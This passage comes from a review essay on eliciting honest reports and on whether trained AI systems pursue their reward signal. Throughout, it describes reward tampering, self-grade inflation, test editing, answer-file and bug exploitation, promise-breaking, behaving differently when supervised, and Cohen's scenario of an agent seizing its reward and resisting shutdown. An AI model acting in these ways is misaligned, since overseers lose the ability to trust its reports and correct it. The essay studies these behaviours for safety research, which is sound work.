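4. On some distribution outside S, its behaviour is very bad for U.

To apply the lemma to honesty, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, which forms its own best guess about Y and rewards the agent for giving the same answer. They use the term *evaluation simulator* for an agent that says what the evaluator believes. The human simulator is the case where the evaluator is a person, but the evaluator could also be a program or another AI.

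By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer approves 90% of snippets with a certain kind of overflow bug. An agent that recognises the bug can expect a reward of 0.9 for calling the code correct and 0.1 for calling it incorrect. If the engineer misses the bug only 10% of the time, at random, the rewards are reversed and answering honestly earns more. In this model, random mistakes are therefore fairly harmless, unlike consistent ones.

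Theorem 5.2 applies to evaluators that make no mistakes in training but make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues let U reward the answer that is most likely to be true and let Ũ reward agreement with the evaluator. The two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge where the evaluator makes mistakes. The rest of the proof follows from Lemma 1.

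Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on its assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. It follows almost immediately that the method may output the wrong one. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this, so it rules out a guarantee of honesty but not a method that produces an honest agent 99 times in 100. In practice, it shows that a solution must include something that makes training favor the honest agent, beyond good performance on the cases people can check.

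The theorems also assume that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables, so they do not cover mismatches between human and machine concepts. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answers affect nothing in the environment except its reward, which would be false if a reporter's answers decided what the vault did next. Theorem 5.2 holds without the latter assumption.

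### What could break the tie

Real training methods have an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some of the solutions that fit the data before others. If this bias favours direct translation, the simplest form of training might work. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that translating would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to strengthen a bias towards the translator over the human simulator. Designers could penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of the human stays the same size. To count the people in a room, for example, a translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects. Designers could instead penalise computing time,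 since the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This fails if the human reasoning needed in training takes little enough computation to simulate. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample weaker than the others, and thought that a carefully chosen dataset might still give the translator the advantage.

A third idea is to penalise reporters for relying on the finished video, which is the predictor's last step, since the predictor calculates the diamond's location earlier. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that no human will believe the diamond was stolen, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that looks for the earliest sufficient evidence could stop there and answer that the diamond is safe. Christiano put the chance that some method works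 in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

Experiments suggest that the bias of current language models is not dependable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models at many points during their initial training. Each prompt contained examples of claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. These examples fit the rule "say whether it is true" and the rule "say whether it sounds true" equally well. The models then judged surprising claims, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, they switched back and forth between the two rules, sometimes abruptly. In a related test, where the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3, one model's accuracy on the next sum fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 81.7% within a small fraction of its training.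 These experiments tested prompting, so they are only indirect evidence about a trained reporter.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that aim to get accurate answers to hard questions by training models on easy questions or without labels. They argue that earlier evaluations were too easy, partly because truth was the most prominent feature of the data. When they built datasets with a feature more prominent than truth, no method did reliably well. Combining methods only partly solved the problem.

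Developers could also break the tie between the two reporters by looking inside the system. Theorem 5.2 applies to training that depends only on behaviour, and the reporters behave alike in training but compute their answers differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read a network's internal calculations. Developers could instead change the data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose marking most text as a record that someone made a claim and using a separate notation for the claim itself, so that a question about the facts differs in form from a question about what people say. They specify what the marking must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

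### Training with a description of the evaluator

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to use a model's ability to simulate evaluators. During training, they attach to each example a description of whoever gave the feedback, including their faults. When they use the trained model, they attach a description of a better evaluator than any they had. They hope the model will have learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would reward. They defend the method by arguing that describing flawed feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback.

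In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on politically slanted answers that another AI model had written from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version was trained with the correct position labeled on each example, one with shuffled labels, and one with no labels. The researchers then asked for answers to 1,350 new pairs of opposed political prompts, using an unbiased-evaluator label that had never appeared in training.

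The other experiment used reinforcement learning on sums with one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer, which was wrong half the time, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and endorsing it earned s points. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how suggestible the evaluator was. The label gave s as a percentage of its maximum, from 33% to 100% during training, and was set to 0% when the model was in use.

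| | Before training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums endorsed | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Sums judged correctly | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The endorsement and accuracy figures add up to nearly 100%, so both appear to be shares of all the sums. If so, a rate of 47.9% means the model endorsed almost every wrong answer. Correct labels more than halved that rate on average, but the result depended on the random starting point. Six of nine runs learned to follow the label, and three stayed sycophantic. In the political experiment, correct labels undid about half of the damage from slanted training. The model that graded the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training data, so Harris and colleagues are cautious about the size of that improvement.

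Both tests are easier than the vault. On the sums, endorsing a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so accuracy did not increase the reward for a model without labels. With labels, a model could earn more points by rejecting wrong answers whenever the label was below about 67%. Training therefore already rewarded the desired behaviour under some labels, and the 0% label only extended that pattern. In the vault, no available evaluator would reward a reporter for revealing a theft that no human could detect.

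Harris and colleagues themselves raise the further objection that a model may treat a label as a clue to which real evaluator is judging, rather than as a true description. If the label describes an ideal evaluator, the model might then predict the verdict of the sort of people who write such labels, as a human simulator would. Harris and colleagues expect models to take the labels at face value to some extent, but are unsure how far. Feedback from real evaluators cannot distinguish these two readings of the label, because both predict the same verdicts for every evaluator used in training.

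## Whether trained systems pursue the signal

The idealised agents that use a delusion box maximise their signal by construction, but a trained neural network may not. Training adjusts the network until it earns high reward, but a network trained on thermometer readings could end up pursuing high readings, a warm room, or neither, if it has only picked up habits that usually produce both. The claim that signal objectives fail under strong optimisation applies only to systems that pursue the signal.

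### Two explanations for the same rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to pursue the signal. Cohen explains why in a Hear This Idea interview about the paper, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so mistaken raters are not a problem. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

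The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. In what Cohen calls the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera records. The two models predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

The agent could test the models by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It would then receive a reward of 1 whatever the box displayed, which would refute the distal model. Tampering with the wire behind the camera would only favour a model in which the reward comes from an even later point in the chain. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

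Designers might stage a few cases with paper in front of the camera and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. They would have to do this through another signal, such as a button, so the proximal model can become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the new data as well as the distal model does. This resembles the problem with Arbital's second channel, Q. Cohen still sees some promise in the approach, because each correction makes the proximal model more complicated. With enough corrections, an agent that prefers simple explanations might disregard that model.

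### Six assumptions

Cohen concludes that such an agent would seize control of its reward and stop people from taking it back. In the interview, he sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion and gives cases where several of them fail.

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that a fixed policy can do well |
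| It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information | An agent that Cohen designed to violate this |
| It does not start out far more confident in the distal model than in the proximal one | Chess, where "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a model of the computer running the game |
| Experiments are cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent confined with its operator that cares only about rewards received before the operator leaves |
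| It can beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win | Cohen considers this one clear |

The second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step and that controlling the camera would yield 1 per step if the proximal model is right. The agent assigns that model a probability p, and testing it forgoes one step's reward. Over T steps, the test has an expected gain of about p × 0.2 × T and loses 0.8, so it is worthwhile once T exceeds 4/p. That is 4,000 steps if p is one in a thousand, but 4 billion if p is one in a billion. A highly intelligent agent might therefore never run the test if it plans over a short period or begins almost certain of the distal model.

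The last two assumptions affect what the agent does with the answer. Cohen expects people to shut down an agent they catch tampering, so tampering is a poor plan unless the agent can stop them. An agent that had already accepted the proximal model but could not overpower anyone might keep doing honest work, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about its goal.

The most disputed assumptions are the first, that the agent treats its reward as something to explain, and the third, that it then gives serious weight to the proximal explanation.

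### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the usual picture of an agent that wants reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A note that he added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust a network directly, without learning a model of how the environment produces reward. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the adjustment after each action is proportional to

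(r − b) × ∇ log π(a | h).

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the network gives to action a after history h, r is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline such as the recent average reward. ∇ is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make the action more likely. The update makes the action more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below it. The reward only sets the size and sign of the change, and the network may never receive r as an input or represent it.

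On this view, reward strengthens whatever calculations led to the rewarded action. Suppose the household robot has always earned its reward by turning on the radiator when the air is cold, and has never put a lamp under the thermometer. Training has repeatedly strengthened only its use of the radiator. A more capable version of the robot might work out that the lamp would raise the reading and still have no tendency to use it. It would then be pursuing a hidden state, the warmth of the room, even though nobody had defined an objective over that state.

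Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without receiving reward. Earning a lot of reward during training doesn't show which one an agent would choose.

In the interview, Cohen replies by imagining an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do well, the agent has to find out what each new game rewards, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for. That observation reaches the agent through a physical process, which the agent could interfere with. Cohen also doubts that a system could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to maximise it.

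The two views differ less than they seem to for narrow systems. Others would say a chess program simply wants to win, while Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes only from winning, and he regards these descriptions as equivalent. In his terms, the program has an enormous inductive bias in favour of the distal model, so his third assumption fails. The remaining disagreement is about how often training gives more general systems this bias.

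People are a possible counterexample to Cohen's view. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test behaviour only in the real world. People have not had time to adapt to sperm banks, for instance. A training algorithm with a world model could test a policy on thousands of imagined situations and eliminate behaviour that misses available reward. This reply is strongest for model-based training, which Turner's essay does not cover.

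Turner's objection refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces signal-maximisers by definition, but it does not give designers a way to train a robot that cares about warm rooms. As in Arbital's restricted phase, the outcome depends on how training generalises. If the robot tries the lamp during training and gets more reward than usual, the formula above makes it more likely to use the lamp again. So whether a system pursues the hidden state can depend on which actions it happened to try.

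Language models also complicate Turner's original argument. Training can't strengthen thoughts about reward in a robot that starts with no concept of reward, but a language model has been trained on text about graders, reward functions and reward hacking before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, although he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

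### Letting a model set its own grade

Anthropic ran an early test of reward tampering in language models. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to its own reward code. The model changed the code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. It could therefore generalise from milder gaming to reward tampering, but very rarely did. The models tested are now several generations old.

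In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) made tampering much easier. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing sums with one-digit numbers, and summarising news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

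They compared three conditions:

- *Control*: the reward is the true score on the task.
- *Honest*: the model also grades its own answer, but the reward is still the true score.
- *Selfgrade*: the model's own grade is the reward.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from the link between the grade and the reward. Africa and Ting prove that in the Selfgrade condition, if tampering always yields the maximum reward of 1 and honest work yields at most r on average, then tampering now is worth at least 1 − r more than working now, however much the agent discounts the future.

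On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. *Grade inflation*, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, compared with 0.55 in the Honest condition. The model was therefore badly overconfident even in the Honest condition, where its grades had no effect on its reward. Part of the difference between the two conditions may reflect worse summaries instead of higher grades, because inflation also rises when accuracy falls.

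Grade inflation was lower on the clearer tasks. It was about 0.20 for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition, and near zero or negative for reviews and sums in the Honest condition. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on sums in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its grades and still do the task.

This experiment fits Turner's account as well as Cohen's. The grade was an ordinary part of the model's output, and REINFORCE strengthened high grades because reward followed them, so the models may have learned only to write high numbers. An experimenter could test whether they were pursuing reward by changing the rule so that low grades earned more and telling the models about it. A model that pursued reward would start writing low grades at once, without the further training needed to change a habit. The study does show that models quickly learn to tamper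 during training when tampering takes a single easy action. Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to tamper, though Africa and Ting warn that a more aware model could still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### Observed and hidden scores

Other experiments keep two scores, one that the agent can observe and one that measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments, into text for language models. They gave four models the grid, their position and the available actions, but did not tell them the goal or what earned reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each environment.

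Three of the environments bear on signals:

- *Tomato Watering*: the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket makes all of them look watered. This is a case of sensor tampering.
- *Absent Supervisor*: a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but lowers the observed one only when a supervisor is present.
- *Boat Race*: the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, and should complete laps. It can instead step back and forth over one arrow.

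| Observed score / hidden score | Tomato Watering | Absent Supervisor | Boat Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 / 3.64 | 14.81 / 0.41 | −18.98 / −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 / 3.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | 9.43 / 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 / 5.01 | 22.49 / 5.39 | −19.94 / −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 / 3.78 | 25.80 / 12.30 | 24.07 / 48.42 |

In Tomato Watering, three of the four models had a higher observed score than hidden score, which is consistent with using the bucket. But the highest possible observed score is about 55, and even GPT-5-mini earned only about a quarter of that. An agent that aimed at the observed score would have done much better.

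Absent Supervisor gives similar evidence, because the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. An agent that pursued the observed score would have taken it only when the supervisor was absent, since crossing the tile under supervision reduced its reward. The models seem to have taken the shortest route to the exit without accounting for the penalty.

Because the prompts left out the goal, a gap between the scores can also mean the model misunderstood the task. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that the Thinking version reached without that instruction. They conclude that the missing goal is not the main cause of the gap, but they ran this check in only one environment. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. In an environment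 that tests whether agents resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward in four environments, which did not include Tomato Watering. They used GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that do better than the others. Before this training, the small models had low scores and no such gap between their observed and hidden scores. Afterwards, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 in Absent Supervisor. In Boat Race, the two largest models had an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, because they stepped back and forth over one arrow.

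Reward training therefore opened a gap between the signal and the goal, as the argument predicts, but the trained models were not good at maximising the signal. Completing laps in Boat Race would have earned an observed score of about 50, more than twice what they got. They never tried a full lap, so GRPO had no successful lap to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which leads them to the nearest source of reward before they have explored anything else. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. More detailed feedback on individual steps didn't help in the environments where the researchers tried it, and neither did a longer memory.

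These results support Turner's description of how reward works, but they are not reassuring. A system can damage the intended goal without pursuing the signal, because training can strengthen a bad shortcut that the system found early. Such a system would be less likely than Cohen's agent to look for new ways to tamper.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change a model's beliefs about what earns reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this test. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

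Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants would not work well, because the model might disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. In one such attempt, GPT-5.5 took the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences for a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*, training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a claim as true.

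They also had to deal with *belief transfer*. If a model learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style, it may infer that users prefer that style too, and adopt it to please the users. The documents therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. The method has four steps:

1. Write documents in which the grader prefers one option and the other party prefers the opposite.
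2. Write a matching set with the preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set, about 20 million tokens per copy.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, and compare how often they choose the first option.

R₁ is the rate at which one copy uses option f when the grader wants f, and R₂ is the rate at which the other copy uses f when the grader wants the opposite. If R₁ − R₂ is positive, the model follows the grader more than the other party. To compare options with different starting rates, the researchers usually report logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R)). The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the copies can't imitate an example.

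The options were mostly matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The researchers first tried the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users favoured the grader over users on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of a model that already leaned towards the grader.

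They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with any other party. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how strongly the checkpoints favoured one over the other changed little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints just absorbed the documents better, since that should have affected every pair.

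In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
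|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of these documents, so documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed its behaviour. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made it keep nearly all its promises. For the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make any model more honest, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a model had to choose between falsifying a report and failing its task.

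In the 9% condition, the late checkpoint behaved honestly even though the documents described leaders who wanted it to finish the task. Its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, much as the human simulator's accuracy depends on what people can see. Someone watching only those trials couldn't detect this dependence and would think the model was trustworthy. The checkpoint also gave up the task for what it believed would earn reward, so in this test, at least, it came close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

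Training a model to hack its reward had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to edit the tests on coding problems instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how much each model's use of one coding style changed with the grader's preference, averaged over the three other parties. For gpt-oss-120b, the change rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after the hacking training. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger effect suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned to satisfy graders in general, not just to edit tests.

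### How consistent the behaviour is

The o3 results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its signal, but they come from one training run. The increase was clear on short Python problems and the promise task. It was smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and coding tasks that involved moral dilemmas. In those settings, the models may have sought reward less or failed to recall the documents. Recall was poor in some environments even when a model could answer direct questions about the same facts.

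Their definition also doesn't specify the model's ultimate aim. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or use it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. Both models would look the same while a grader was present. A model that used approval to protect another goal would have no reason to please graders that no longer affected that goal, whereas Cohen's agent would keep securing its reward indefinitely.

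Evidence from other models is similarly mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes without any mention of grading in the prompt or the model's written reasoning. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader that grew during training. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%, which is a high rate but still a minority.

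A model with a settled goal of maximising its score should take most of the easy opportunities to do so. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* planted such opportunities in 21 text games, including a file with the answer, a bug in the game's code and a copy of the opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, the average share of trials with at least one hack ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also varied widely by type of opportunity. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trials but tried to alter what the opponent saw in only 5.7%. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file but exploited the bug in 28% of trials. Some models may have missed an opportunity, so these rates don't measure willingness alone.

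Telling models they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing had little effect on how often they hacked, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in all five models tested but did not eliminate it. In a series of word games with a shared memory, models often played several games before their first hack and then almost always hacked again. They could have been repeating a strategy they had found to work, which does not require a standing desire for reward.

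Partial reward-seeking that varies by model and setting therefore fits the experiments better than a settled goal does. A model might pursue its grader's approval on coding problems, where it has had the most reinforcement learning, but follow ordinary habits of helpfulness in conversation. Developers cannot assume that test results from one setting hold in the other.

More training could also make the problem harder to detect. A model that correctly predicts its grader earns high reward, so training does not discourage this strategy. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn only that graders in that setting reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training, since a sudden rise could warn developers that the grader was rewarding something they did not intend. A low result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers had to revise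 their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and a future model might recognise the implanted beliefs and hide its reaction to them.

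## Objectives over histories and over the agent's beliefs

In the earlier comparison of three plans for earning diamonds, only the agent that scored predicted states preferred a real diamond to fakes taped over its lens. No sensor gives the agent the state of the world, so designers who want such an agent have to build the objective's input from what the agent does have, which is its beliefs and a complete record of its actions and observations.

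### Applying utility to a learned model

Bill Hibbard proposed using beliefs as a remedy for the delusion box. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history, then applies its utility function to the states of that model. It uses a reading of 21 °C only as evidence about the room.

In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard illustrates the idea with Hibbard's own choice not to become addicted to methamphetamine. Hibbard's world model predicts that addiction would end Hibbard's concern for health and family. Hibbard cares about both now, so the predicted future looks bad, however pleasant the drug would be.

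This example combines two safeguards. Hibbard judges the future by present values, which is also the remedy for reward function tampering. Applying those values to health itself, rather than to the feeling of being healthy, is the remedy for tampering with inputs. Someone who judged the future by present values but valued feeling healthy might take a drug that produced that feeling during a serious illness.

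Judging plans by a model protects whatever values the agent already has, including bad ones. *Reward Function Design*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, uses an example almost identical to the one above. In Byrnes's account, the brain's reward function would score an addictive drug highly, but people choose plans with a learned value function, which can give the drug a low score. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant and so brings the reward function into line with the value function. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent overruling it.

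In the apricot example, changing the input changes the scores because an agent that has just put a plastic apricot on the plate knows the plate holds no real one, even if the observer is almost certain to press the button.

| | Real apricot | Fake, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected presses | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Agent's belief that an apricot is on the plate | 1 | 0 |
| Expected presses, counted only if the agent believes an apricot is there | 0.90 | 0 |

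Designers who want to keep the observer involved could use the last row. The real apricot still scores 0.90, but a better fake no longer helps the agent.

### Whether an agent can fool itself

An objective over beliefs might seem to invite a new kind of cheating, in which the agent arranges to receive good news. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't gain this way. Before it acts, the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely it is to end up with each, must equal its present belief about the result of the action:

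Σₒ P(o | h, a) × P(apricot | h, a, o) = P(apricot | h, a).

Suppose the agent takes an apricot at random from a bowl in which half are plastic, and that a close look correctly tells real from plastic nine times in ten. After looking, the agent will be either 90% or 10% sure that the apricot is real, with equal probability, so the average is still 50%. If the agent picks a plastic one on purpose, the right-hand side is 0, so every possible image must leave its belief at 0, however realistic the apricot looks.

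An agent could get around this by erasing its memory of choosing the fake, so that it would later see an apricot and believe it was real. But in the design Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent scores a plan using the beliefs its present model would produce along the way. That model retains the agent's earlier beliefs and actions, so a plan to fake the apricot and then forget still scores 0.

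The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail seriously in ways much simpler than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. That is a fair point about ordinary mistakes, but an agent that searches thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted outcome will tend to find plans that its model overrates, so a rare error can have a large effect on what it does.

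### Reading the belief state

A belief-based reward function has to locate the apricot in the agent's belief state, which may be a long list of unlabelled numbers. Everitt and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. An agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 is a warm room, state 2 is a cold one, and the reward function returns the first number. The reward is then 0.9 with the first model and 0.1 with the second, although the agent's belief about the room is the same.

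| Agent's belief | First model stores | Reward | Second model stores | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the room is warm | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% sure the room is cold | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

When the second model replaces the first, the agent knows as much about the room as before, but it now gets more reward by keeping the room cold. Tampering or ordinary further training could cause this replacement. A milder form of this problem affects existing methods that give an agent bonus rewards based on its own world model. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that recomputing the bonus while the model is still changing can give the same stored experience a different reward.

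How an agent responds to the prospect of such a reversal depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. They then make two claims about the kinds of agent they defined for reward function tampering:

- A TI-considering agent, which takes into account that its later decisions may follow a different objective, may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8).
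- A TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if its present model would guide all its later actions, has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9).

The first agent might resist training that would improve its predictions, unless each change to the model came with a matching change to the reward function. The second agent accepts the training, but it will then chill the house if nobody updates the reward function.

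Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tests a safeguard against such reversals in very small simulated worlds. In one, people ask for water that may be poisoned, and a network learns how acceptable each action is for the person affected. Balogh defines harm by what happens to that person, not by any token of thanks the network receives. When further learning changes the network's internal representation, the procedure looks for a new readout that recovers all the required judgements by a set margin without very large weights. If there isn't one, it rejects the update.

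In a second world, the network prepared a response before saying it to someone, and Balogh deliberately trained it to push a harmless and a harmful response closer together in its representation. The protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. The safeguard needs a list of required judgements to check against. Balogh can write one for a finite world, but nobody has one for a system that recognises situations people don't.

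A reward function can also misread the belief state from the start. The apricot agent's belief state presumably contains both its estimate that an apricot is on the plate and its estimate that the observer will press the button. If designers fit the reward function to cases where the two estimates agree, it may end up tracking the second. The fake then scores 0.99 against 0.90 for the real apricot, as it did when the reward was the button press itself. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator. Everitt and colleagues accept that their scheme works only if the reward function interprets belief states accurately, since otherwise the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. They argue that accurate interpretation is possible at least in principle, because the relationship between states and belief states remains stable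 when the agent has no motive to alter its model.

The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the diamonds only if their positions could affect later observations. They can on the rocks-and-diamonds grid, because the agent's view starts out clear and the agent can clear it again after covering it with fakes. Everitt and colleagues add that a reward function could give reward only when the belief state shows clearly that the task is complete. In the fruit-bowl example, requiring 90% confidence would give the agent a reason to inspect the fruit, since its confidence would otherwise never exceed 50%.

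Byrnes suggests that human brains have rewards that respond to beliefs. If only the sight of a large spider felt bad, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor feeds into the brain's reward signal and extends it from spiders in view to spiders a person has reason to think are nearby. This is a hypothesis about the brain, but designers would want a reward function with the same property.

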